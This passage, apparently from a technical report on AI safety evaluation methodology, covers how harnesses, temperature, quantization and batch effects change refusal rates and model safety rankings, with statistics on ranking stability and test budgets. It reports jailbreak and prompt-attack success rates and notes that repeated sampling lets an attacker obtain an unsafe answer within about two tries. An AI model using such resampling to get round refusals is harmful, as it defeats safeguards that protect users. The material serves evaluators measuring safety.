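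Leaving out features doesn't necessarily make a harness worse. Mini-SWE-agent has a single tool and doesn't condense the history, yet it performed about as well as Claude Code. The minimal harness in the thesis's experiment had other limitations too, and in its logs the agent often found a plausible fix but used up its 50 steps or broke something else. Operators choosing between well-maintained products should expect smaller differences than the ones in that experiment.

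The effect of the harness also depends on the kind of task. OpenClaw and Hermes were both tested on everyday tasks and, in *HarnessRisk*, under attack. Their average failure rates are nearly equal on everyday tasks, at 15.0% and 14.9%, but differ under attack, at 55.2% and 42.4%. These averages cover different models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro ran in both studies. Its failure rate is 2.0 percentage points higher in Hermes than in OpenClaw on everyday tasks, and 11.4 points higher under attack. The higher overall failure rate under attack doesn't explain the larger gap, since the odds of failure in Hermes are 1.1 times those in OpenClaw on everyday tasks and 1.6 times under attack.

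This is probably because everyday safety failures are usually mistakes about the contents of files, which every harness lets the model read. Whether an attack succeeds depends more on how clearly the harness separates trusted instructions from other text and what it lets the agent do next. The comparison is only suggestive, because *HarnessRisk* used a March version of OpenClaw, while Koc and colleagues used an October version. OpenClaw's developers may have fixed some weaknesses in between. Running the same versions and models on both sets of tasks would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the updates.

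## Measuring the effect of sampling settings, compression and repeated runs

An assistant can refuse a request in one run and comply with it in another, even when the model, system prompt and harness stay the same. Some of this variation depends on settings such as temperature and numerical precision, and the rest is chance. These settings can make individual decisions much less predictable without changing the average safety score, so evaluators need to measure both the average and how much decisions vary between runs.

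### Why identical requests get different answers

At each step, the model gives every token a score z, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a reply can open with either a refusal or "Sure", and the refusal's score is higher by 2. The model then opens with "Sure" 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 2% of the time at 0.5, and never at zero. Whether the model refuses depends mostly on the first few tokens of its reply, according to earlier research cited by Kaya (2026) in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so reusing a seed repeats the draws and produces identical text if the probabilities are also identical.

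The probabilities can differ slightly between runs, though, because computers round, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. The order in which a server adds numbers can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models aren't deterministic even at temperature zero. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it attributes this mainly to unpredictable changes in server load, and therefore in batch size. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and so change the rest of the output.

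In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran each prompt five times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. Identical outputs are possible under controlled conditions, though. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models at temperature zero on a single Apple computer, every reply matched the original token for token.

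### Average rates and unstable decisions

In this invented example, an evaluator sends five requests ten times each at two temperatures.

| | Unsafe at low temperature | Unsafe at high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Requests 2 to 5, each | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average rate | 20% | 20% |
| Requests with mixed decisions | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A benchmark that reports only the average would show no effect of temperature. An operator would notice one, because at the low temperature there is a single faulty request to fix, while at the high temperature anyone who wants an unsafe answer can ask again. The variance of a single outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at both temperatures, but it comes entirely from differences between requests at the low temperature and entirely from chance at the high temperature.

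Researchers often measure instability with the flip rate, the share of requests that get different decisions across repeated runs. This rate rises with the number of runs. If a request has a probability p = 20% of getting an unsafe answer, the decisions will differ 67% of the time with five runs and 99% of the time with twenty. The chance that any two runs differ, 2p(1 − p), is 32% however many runs there are, so it is a better measure for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

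Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, as an agent does when deciding whether to call a tool. Compressing a 27-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changed 436 answers from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the model's score fell by only six questions out of 31,275.

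### Temperature

Larsen tested four open models on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures with five seeds each. A judge labeled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label across their 20 responses. The table shows the percentage of prompts that received more than one label across the five seeds at each temperature.

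| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% to 19.4%, but full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that some responses at this temperature were too incoherent to be useful, and the labels had no category for incoherence. The effect of temperature on stability also depends on the weights. Llama was nearly the most stable model at a temperature of 0 and the least stable at 1.

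Many of the flips were between refusal and partial compliance. The average flip rate across models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, and Zhang's judge was also least consistent on them. The judge itself caused some of the flips. In at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero, it gave different labels to identical text.

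Instability also helps attackers. In 454 pairings of prompt and model, the model complied fully at least once in 20 responses. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need two attempts for the median pairing.

Temperature can also change the average behavior of some models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made all the Llama-based models more harmful on average but had no visible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

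Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three levels of precision and six temperatures. They ran 161 of the 162 combinations and collected about 322,000 responses. Higher temperatures made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. The flip rate reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1.

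### Compression

Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Quantization rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits, and a 4-bit copy takes up about a quarter of the space. The copy counts as a different model under the convention adopted earlier.

Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit compression left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model before compression, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

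Prasad and Pal also tested whether compression and high temperature compound each other's effect on attack success. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on the original model at temperature zero, 14% after compression alone and 13% at high temperature alone. If the two effects simply add, attacks on the compressed model at high temperature should succeed 17% of the time. A result of 15% would be sub-additive, and one of 20% would mean the two changes compound. Prasad and Pal measure this with a Compound Degradation Index, where values below zero indicate sub-additive effects. The index ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative, so the two changes did not systematically compound. The combination can still be less safe than the original model when the index is negative, as in the 15% example.

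Kaya's experiments show that the reassuring count of seven out of nine is a poor guide to how any particular copy will behave. Kaya compared three small models with their compressed copies at temperature zero. One test started the model's reply with a few compliant words, and another used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick the model into complying. In the first test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content more often than the original, by 6.2 percentage points. In the second, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm.

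To test whether any errors as large as the rounding errors would have the same effect, Kaya made six copies of each model with random errors of that size. Their behavior shifted by an average of only +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Copies with the actual rounding errors reversed in sign moved in the opposite direction from the 4-bit copies, though neither shift was significant by itself. The changes therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Because that pattern differs between compression methods, an evaluator can't treat "4-bit" as a single setting. AWQ, the 4-bit method that Prasad and Pal used, shifted Qwen by 4.8 points but had no clear effect on Llama.

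Standard quality checks can miss changes in refusal behavior caused by compression. According to Kaya's summary of Kadadekar's audit, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026), refusal rates changed by up to 57 points in some compressed copies, but by no more than 3 in any copy using the popular Q4_K_M format. Operators can also compress the KV cache, the model's stored intermediate results for the conversation so far. This doesn't change the weights, so it counts as configuration. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* and found no level of cache compression that was safe for all of them. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, although its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%.

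### Batches, restarts and the size of chance

Batch conditions have a small effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) first tested three small models in different batch conditions. Automated scoring found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of labels on ordinary knowledge questions. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were genuine, which lowers the safety figure to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%, and safety labels were no more likely to change than the others. Changes toward refusal outnumbered changes toward compliance by 159 to 81.

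Kadadekar also reran 55 of the sensitive cases. With the standard serving software, 22 changed again, but none changed with a version whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes.

The table compares how often decisions changed for different reasons.

| What changed | Study | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Batch conditions | Kadadekar, 15 models | 0–2.4% |
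| Restart, serving software or batch size | Blagojevich and Sunderland | 0–0.9% |
| Compression to 8 bits | Blagojevich and Sunderland | 0.9–2.1% |
| Compression to 4 bits | Blagojevich and Sunderland | 3.5–5.8% |
| Compression to 8 bits | Kaya | 3.0–10.1% |
| Compression to 4 bits | Kaya | 8.0–18.5% |
| Nothing but the random draws, at temperature 0.7 | Kaya | 15.1–18.9% |

Kaya's rates are higher partly because replies with a compliant opening are often on the border between refusing and complying. The last row shows why comparing single responses can be misleading. At a temperature of 0.7, the original and its 4-bit copy disagreed on 18.1% of prompts for Qwen and 19.4% for Llama, but two runs of the original already disagreed on 15.1% and 18.9%. An evaluator with one response from each version could easily attribute changes to compression that were mostly due to chance. Kaya's 8-bit copies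 had no significant effect on the average rate in this test, even though they changed up to a tenth of the labels.

### Models with a fixed temperature

Most of this evidence comes from small open models, and Larsen cautions that larger or closed ones may behave differently. Outsiders can't repeat the temperature experiments on several frontier models. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells operators to omit temperature, and the models always think before answering. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna restrict temperature unless operators turn reasoning off, but doing that to test temperature would change two settings at once.

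Where a model's temperature is fixed, evaluators can't vary it, and the main setting left to test is reasoning effort, which Koc and colleagues varied. Evaluators also can't set the temperature to zero to suppress chance variation, so they have to repeat runs. Liu and Han reran coding tasks in the same harness and found that current models vary between runs. If an evaluator tests an open model at temperature zero and a closed one at its fixed setting, the open model may look more consistent only because of the temperature. It is fairer to test the open model at the temperature its operator will use.

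### How many repeats catch a rare failure

Larsen estimates how many responses are needed to find a model's usual decision on a prompt. For Llama at a temperature of 1, one response matches the majority of five for 90.3% of prompts, and three responses match it for 94.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the majority includes the responses being tested. Using the majority also hides rare failures, since a prompt that gets 2 harmful answers in 20 responses is still counted as refused.

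Suppose one particular wording of an address change leads the bank's assistant to skip verification once in 100 runs. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the bank needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

or 299 runs. Ten runs would reveal the failure less than 10% of the time, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs would take 2,995.

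Estimating the average failure rate over all customer requests calls for a different use of the same budget. The squared standard error of that average is

variance between requests / number of requests + variance from chance / total runs

Suppose the average failure rate is 10%, and the variance of single outcomes, 0.09, comes half from differences between requests and half from chance. Running 300 requests once each estimates the average with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, while running 30 requests ten times each gives 4.1. New requests therefore improve the estimate more than repeated runs do. But running each request only once can't distinguish one request that always fails from many that fail occasionally.

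The figure of 299 holds only if the runs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also assumes independence and warns that shared server conditions can correlate the responses, which would make the estimates look more certain than they are. If a system is fully deterministic, like Kaya's at temperature zero, all 299 runs would return the same text and count as a single observation.

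## Testing whether a safety ranking survives a change of configuration

A new configuration can make every model less safe and still leave the safest model in first place. It can also change the ranking without changing the average score, so anyone choosing between models has to test the ranking directly. Kendall's tau compares two rankings, a flip rate measures how often the order of two models differs across configurations, and the generalizability coefficient estimates how well an overall score would carry over to other harnesses and benchmarks.

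### Why only interactions can reorder models

Take the earlier equation for a score, μ + α_m + β_c + γ_mc + ε, and leave chance aside. Subtracting Model B's score from Model A's in the same configuration gives

lead of A over B = (α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ac − γ_Bc)

The configuration's main effect, β_c, cancels because it is the same for both models. A harness that lowers every model's score by 18 points therefore doesn't change the ranking. The first bracket is A's average lead, which is the same in every configuration. Only the difference between the two interactions varies with the configuration, and it reverses the order when it has the opposite sign to the average lead and is larger in magnitude.

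In the five-by-four grid of Gringras's results, GPT-5.2 leads Llama 4 by 1.7 points on average. In direct calls, the interactions add 4.7 points to that lead, making it 6.4. Under map-reduce, they subtract 3.1, so Llama 4 leads by 1.4. The interactions under map-reduce have a much larger effect on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, subtracting 9.9 points from Opus's lead. But Opus leads by 11.7 points on average, so it stays ahead by 1.8. A ranking can't reverse without an interaction, but even a large interaction may not reverse it.

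Some interactions arise only because percentages can't go above 100 or below 0. These interactions can't reverse a ranking, because converting the scores to odds or logits doesn't change the ranking within any configuration.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, calculate the same γ terms, which they call interaction residuals, for agents on six benchmarks. They measure how often a run ends normally with a result that can be graded, which is a measure of reliability, not safety. The residuals change sign between benchmarks, so a pairing of model and harness that does unusually well on one kind of task can do unusually badly on another. This makes it risky to predict a reversal on one test from results on a different one.

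### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau checks every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the five-by-four grid, the models rank Opus, GPT-5.2, Mistral, DeepSeek, Llama 4 under direct calls and Opus, Llama 4, Mistral, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek under map-reduce. Of the ten pairs of models, six keep their order and four reverse, so τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

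That looks like an almost complete reshuffle, but tau counts a reversal by a tenth of a point the same as one by 20 points. The standard error of a lead, if we treat the two models' results as independent, is

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

With about 2,600 responses per cell and scores near 70%, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is 1.3 points, so a lead below about 2.5 points could be due to the choice of items. The true threshold is probably somewhat lower, because the models answered mostly the same items. The table gives the leads for the four reversed pairs.

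| Pair | Direct calls | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Mistral | GPT-5.2 by 0.5 | Mistral by 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 | GPT-5.2 by 6.4 | Llama 4 by 1.4 |
| Mistral and Llama 4 | Mistral by 5.9 | Llama 4 by 1.1 |
| DeepSeek and Llama 4 | DeepSeek by 3.2 | Llama 4 by 12.8 |

Among the pairs that change order, only DeepSeek and Llama 4 each lead by more than sampling error in one of the two configurations. The gap between GPT-5.2 and Mistral is within sampling error in both. In the other two pairs, a clear lead in direct calls shrinks to a statistical tie under map-reduce, which matters to a buyer but isn't evidence that Llama 4 is the safer model there. Opus stays ahead of Llama 4, but its 1.8-point lead under map-reduce is also within sampling error, so its first place there isn't secure.

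Even the one clear reversal came largely from the multiple-choice format. In Gringras's rerun of 200 questions, restoring the answer options cut Llama 4's lead over DeepSeek from 42 safe answers to two. Nine of the ten pairs among the five models then ranked in the same order as in direct calls, and Llama 4 and DeepSeek were the only exception. An operator whose users never send lettered options has little reason to expect this reversal.

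The two-agent harness hardly changes the pooled safety rate, but compared with direct calls, it reverses four pairs of models and leaves DeepSeek and Llama 4 tied at 70.8%, for a tau of 0.1. The ranking changes this much because the harness brings the scores of the four models behind Opus closer together. They span 6.4 points in direct calls and 1.8 points in the two-agent harness, which is close enough that sampling error alone could put them in almost any order. ReAct reverses only one pair, for a tau of 0.8.

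Tau is also a coarse measure when there are few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 49 of those have a tau of at least 0.2 with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would reach 0.2 about 41% of the time. Tau is most useful as a reason to look at the individual pairs of models.

### Counting reversals across many configurations

Tau compares two configurations at a time, which becomes unwieldy with dozens of them. Li and colleagues instead take one pair of models and count the configurations in which each scores higher. If Model A wins in N₊ configurations and Model B in N₋, then

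flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / number of configurations

The flip rate for a pair of models is the share of configurations that go against the more common verdict. In the five-by-four grid, GPT-5.2 beats Llama 4 in direct calls and ReAct but loses in the other two configurations, so their flip rate is 2/4, or 50%. DeepSeek beats Llama 4 twice, loses once and ties once, which gives 25%. Opus has a flip rate of zero against every other model.

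Li and colleagues prove that the flip rate is zero exactly when no two configurations in the grid give opposite strict verdicts. The verdict can still vary when the flip rate is zero, because a model may win in some configurations and tie in others.

The flip rate can't exceed 50%, because the less common verdict can't be in the majority. With four configurations, a rate of 50% means only that they split two against two. The flip rate also doesn't account for the size of each lead. DeepSeek and Llama 4 are the only pair with a clear reversal, but their flip rate is half that of GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, whose reversed leads are both within sampling error.

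The study applied the measure to three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. Most benchmarks have 36 configurations scored from written answers, which combine four prompt templates, three sampling settings and three numbers of worked examples. Another 12 are scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, uses only those 12. Across the three models and five benchmarks, the total is 612 cells. The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orderings appeared in at least one configuration. The core tier leaves out the step-by-step prompt and the temperature of 0.7.

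| Benchmark | Configurations | Highest flip rate | Orderings | Core tier: flip rate | Core tier: orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 47.9% | 5 | 40.7% | 4 |
| BBQ | 48 | 43.8% | 4 | 40.7% | 3 |
| ToxiGen | 48 | 35.4% | 5 | 44.4% | 4 |
| XSTest | 48 | 29.2% | 6 | 33.3% | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 12 | 25.0% | 3 | 0% | 2 |

On XSTest, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, an evaluator could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing among documented settings. One of the six appears only at a temperature of 0.7. All six remain when the analysis excludes only the step-by-step prompt, or when it includes only configurations in which the software could read at least 95% of each model's answers.

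XSTest also shows that rankings can reverse without doing so often. It is the only one of the five benchmarks with all six orderings, but an ordering counts even if only one configuration produces it. Its highest flip rate is the second lowest of the five, and for every pair of models, at most 14 of the 48 configurations go against the more common verdict. The number of orderings matters for ruling out cherry-picked rankings, while the flip rate is more useful for judging how far to trust an ordinary result.

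The flip rate still isn't the probability that an operator will get the opposite verdict, because it counts every configuration equally, however many people use it. Some of the disagreement also comes from mixing the two scoring methods. On TruthfulQA, the 12 configurations that compare probabilities all rank the models the same way, while the 36 based on written answers have a flip rate of 36.1%. Combining the two groups raises the rate to 47.9%. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the configurations based on written answers have a flip rate of 36.1% on their own, so mixing the methods can't explain the reversals there.

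A more basic problem is that the measure counts every lead, however small. Each benchmark has about 295 items, so a lead under roughly 7 points could easily change with a different set of items. If two models were equally good and each of the 48 configurations favored one or the other at random, their flip rate would average about 44%, almost exactly the figure for BBQ. A high flip rate may therefore mean that the benchmark can't separate the two models, rather than that some settings favor one model and some favor the other.

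Li and colleagues offer some evidence that the rankings are not just noise. They checked four of the 48 configurations on three random subsets of TruthfulQA, each with 80% of the items, and the ranking stayed the same in all four. This is a small check, though, and the subsets overlap heavily. They also reran 18 combinations of benchmark and configuration at 16-bit precision instead of the main grid's 4-bit, and the ranking changed in only one.

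### Deriving the generalizability coefficient

An evaluator who publishes one overall score per model wants to know whether the differences between those scores would hold up in other harnesses and on other benchmarks. Suppose every model runs in H harnesses on B benchmarks, and we treat all three factors as random. A model's overall score is then the sum of its own main effect, the averages of its interactions, and terms for the harnesses and benchmarks that are identical for every model. The identical terms can't affect the differences between models. The variance of the remaining parts is

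σ²_m + σ²_mh/H + σ²_mb/B + σ²_mhb/(H × B)

Here σ²_m is the variance component for models, σ²_mh and σ²_mb are those for the interactions of model with harness and with benchmark, and σ²_mhb is the three-way interaction together with chance. Averaging over H harnesses divides the model-harness interaction by H, and the other terms shrink in the same way. The generalizability coefficient G is the share of this variance that belongs to the models themselves:

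G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mh/H + σ²_mb/B + σ²_mhb/(H × B))

G is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' overall scores in this evaluation and in a second one with new harnesses and benchmarks. If G were 1, the differences between models would carry over perfectly, and if it were 0, they would be no help in predicting the second set of scores.

Gringras estimates G at 0.251 for five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks. His model component is 6.9 squared percentage points, so G's denominator is 6.9/0.251, or about 27.5. The other 20.6 come from interactions and chance, mostly the interaction between model and benchmark. He projects that 8 harnesses and 12 benchmarks would raise G to 0.51. We can check this roughly by assuming that all 20.6 come from the model-benchmark interaction. Tripling the number of benchmarks alone would then reduce the 20.6 to 6.9 and raise G to 6.9/13.8,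 or 0.50, so adding harnesses would help much less than adding benchmarks.

The estimated reliability, G, is 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that nobody should approve or reject a deployment based on this overall score. The interval supports that practical conclusion, but not the claim that overall safety scores are unreliable, since a value near 0.88 would be very good. The estimate also changes with the data included. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, and it was 0.00 before he removed the faulty records. Quoting 0.25 without the interval would wrongly suggest that the study settled the question.

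### Reversals across benchmarks and across harnesses

A low G doesn't by itself mean that harnesses reorder models. If we keep the same four benchmarks and ask only about new harnesses, the formula has just two terms. Using the variance components from the five-by-four grid,

G = 25.4 / (25.4 + 12.7/4) = 0.89

with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.99 if the effects are normally distributed. A score from one harness would have a G of 0.67. Much of this reliability comes from Opus, however. Without it, the estimated model component is negative and G falls to zero, so the grid offers no evidence of a stable order among the other four.

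The much lower figure of 0.251 mainly reflects how models change rank from one benchmark to another, which is easy to see in direct calls. The sycophancy scores below are published. The refusal scores, from a benchmark that tests whether models refuse the right requests, are approximate values calculated from Gringras's overall and multiple-choice results.

| Model | Sycophancy | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
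| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | about 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | about 55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | about 66 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | about 78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | about 82 |

Opus ranks first on both benchmarks, but the other four models rank in the opposite order. Six of the ten pairs of models reverse, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.2, and in four of those six the leads exceed sampling error on both benchmarks. Changing the harness from direct calls to map-reduce on the same benchmarks reversed only one pair with leads that exceeded sampling error under both harnesses.

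Both benchmark rankings are right, because GPT-5.2 is less sycophantic than Llama 4 but handles refusals worse. An operator can choose the benchmark closest to its own risks. A reversal across harnesses is a bigger problem because the models change places on the property the operator cares about. Direct calls, ReAct and the two-agent harness rank the five models identically on sycophancy, and only map-reduce changes the leader. Opus goes from 6.5 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 13.6 points behind it, and both gaps are larger than sampling error would explain. The average over four benchmarks hides this change because Opus stays first overall.

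### Do clear gaps persist?

One hypothesis is that clear gaps between models persist when the configuration changes, and only models with similar scores change places. The test of system prompts on *HumanAgencyBench* fits this, since the two leading models stayed far ahead while models in the middle swapped places. *ShellBench*, a study of everyday tasks by Koc and colleagues, provides a larger test, with eleven models in five harnesses.

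A safety ranking measured only in OpenClaw would hold in the other four harnesses for models whose failure rates differ by at least 3 percentage points. The eleven models form 55 pairs, and 36 of them are that far apart in OpenClaw. None of those 36 reverses in another harness, excluding the four combinations of model and harness in which 10% to 19% of runs left no files. Of the 19 closer pairs, seven reverse in at least one other harness. Each failure rate comes from 900 runs, so the margin of sampling error is also about 3 points. First place changes too, because GPT-6.1 Sol has a lower failure rate than GPT-6 Astra in Pi, but the two are never more than 1.1 points apart in any harness.

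The result depends on leaving out the runs that produced no files. If they count as safety failures, another eight pairs reverse, some by wide margins. Muse Wonder Full then has the fourth-lowest failure rate in OpenClaw and the second-highest in Claude Code. The safety ranking can be treated as stable by an operator who regards an empty result as a nuisance, but not by one who depends on the agent to complete a safety-critical task.

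*HarnessRisk* contradicts the hypothesis more directly. Of the four shared models, MiniMax M3 has the lowest attack success rate in OpenClaw and Hermes, and GLM-5.2 has the lowest in Nanobot. MiniMax's rate is 23.5 points lower than GLM's in OpenClaw and 9.0 points lower in Hermes, but 14.2 points higher in Nanobot. The differences in OpenClaw and Nanobot exceed sampling error, even if the three runs of each case count as a single observation.

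GLM completed the user's task more often than MiniMax in Nanobot, so it did not win there by doing less work either. Errors by the judge are also an unlikely cause. Its verdicts on whether the attack succeeded matched those of fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample of 360 runs, and its errors would have to favor different models in different harnesses to produce this pattern.

The choice of model accounts for most of the variation in safety in *ShellBench* and, by the earlier calculation from the published attack rates, in *HarnessRisk*. The safest model can still change with the configuration. In *HarnessRisk*, much of the model effect comes from Kimi K2.6, which has the highest attack success rate in every harness and so doesn't affect which model ranks safest.

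The studies differ in how strongly the models and harnesses interact. When two models move from one harness to another, the change in one model's lead over the other contains four interaction terms, one for each pairing of model and harness. If these terms are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, the change has a standard deviation of √4 × σ = 2σ. The table applies this to the published scores. The values include some chance variation, and those for *HarnessRisk* are rough because it has only twelve shared pairings.

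| Study | Typical interaction (σ) | Typical change in a lead (2σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, runs that left files | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| Koc and colleagues, all runs | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Gringras, five models and four harnesses | 3.6 points | 7.1 points |
| *HarnessRisk* | 11.8 points | 23.6 points |

A 5-point lead in one harness is fairly reliable evidence of a lead in another in the first row, but almost worthless as evidence in the last. MiniMax's 23.5-point lead in OpenClaw was far too large to be due to chance but no larger than the typical change between harnesses, so its reversal isn't surprising. The hypothesis holds if a "clear" gap is one that is large compared with the interaction, but not if it is merely statistically significant, because more runs reduce sampling error without reducing the interaction.

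The interaction also seems to be larger in tests that expose models to attacks or dangerous requests. In the coding tasks of Feng and colleagues, GLM-5.3's rate of harm was at least 8 points lower than Kimi K3's in mini-SWE-agent but 33 points higher in Codex. The bank therefore can't use a threshold from everyday tasks to compare models' resistance to attack. A candidate that leads by 10 points in the developer's harness would probably still lead in the bank's own harness on routine tasks, but under attack its chance of leading there would be close to 50%.

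## Deciding how many runs to buy and what to report

A model that leads in one harness may not lead in another, so the bank will want to test more configurations. But each added configuration uses money that could pay for more items, judges or repeated runs. A pilot study can show which of these would improve the result most.

### Planning the budget from a pilot

The pilot crosses a few levels of each factor and estimates their variance components. To predict the precision of a larger test, the evaluator divides each component by the number of levels the test would average over. In simplified form,

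squared standard error = σ²_item/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_judge/J + σ²_chance/(N × V × J × R)

for N items, V equivalent wordings of the prompt, J judges and R repeats. Interactions follow the same rule, so the one between wording and judge would add a term divided by V × J.

Suppose the bank's pilot gives variance components of 400 squared percentage points for items, 9 for wordings, 16 for judges and 400 for chance. With 100 items, one wording, one judge and one run per item, the standard error is √(4 + 9 + 16 + 4), or 5.7 points. The table shows what the bank could get for four times the money, if each verdict is on a fresh run and all verdicts cost the same.

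| Plan | Items | Wordings | Judges | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.7 |
| More items | 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| More wordings | 100 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| More judges | 100 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 |
| More repeats | 100 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| More wordings and judges | 100 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.2 |

The variance component for items is 25 times as large as the one for judges, but the current plan already averages over 100 items and uses only one judge, so adding judges helps most.

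Messing made this kind of projection for 360 possible designs of a test on AILuminate, the safety benchmark on which judges contributed the most variance. The usual design has 141 items, one grading prompt and one judge. Using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by the 49% mentioned earlier, at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and cut the error by only another 5%. Even on the usual design's budget, using fewer items and more judges would cut the error by 9%.

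We can roughly reproduce the 49% from the published shares, assuming they describe the design with five prompts and three judges. The interaction of prompt and judge accounts for only 12.4% of the variance because that design averages it over 15 pairings. With one prompt and one judge, its variance would be 15 times as large and would make up nearly half of the total from the four largest sources. Recalculating those four sources for three prompts and three judges gives a reduction of 49%. A factor with a small share of the variance in a large study can therefore be the main source of error when fewer prompts and judges are used.

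The best plan is different for MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge. Questions account for about 80% of the variance, so under Messing's method the budget goes to new questions until none are left, and then to more prompts. Asking each question three times instead left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same budget.

Two tasks with the same average score can need different numbers of repeat runs. Keller and colleagues describe a set of models that averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models were less consistent when they repeated a logic question, while the table questions differed more from one another, so repeats would help more on the logic task.

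The pilot can be small, since Messing found that a small sample led to the same broad advice as a run eight times its size. But a small pilot is better at showing where to spend the budget than at predicting the exact standard error. With three judges drawn from a normally distributed population, the 95% interval for the judge component extends from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it.

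The pilot should also record costs, which can differ a lot between cells. The nine-cell coding experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cost $216 in total. The full harness cost 71% more than the minimal one with GLM-5.1, but a third less with GPT-5.4.

If the evaluator uses the pilot to improve prompts or settings, the final score has to come from other items. Otherwise, the chosen settings may score well only because they happened to suit the pilot items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result, though it says the right split depends on the total number of items.

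### Why more items can make an interval more misleading

A common confidence interval accounts only for variation between items, so it narrows as the test grows. Adding items doesn't reduce the error from using one judge and one wording, however, and another judge might give a score outside the interval.

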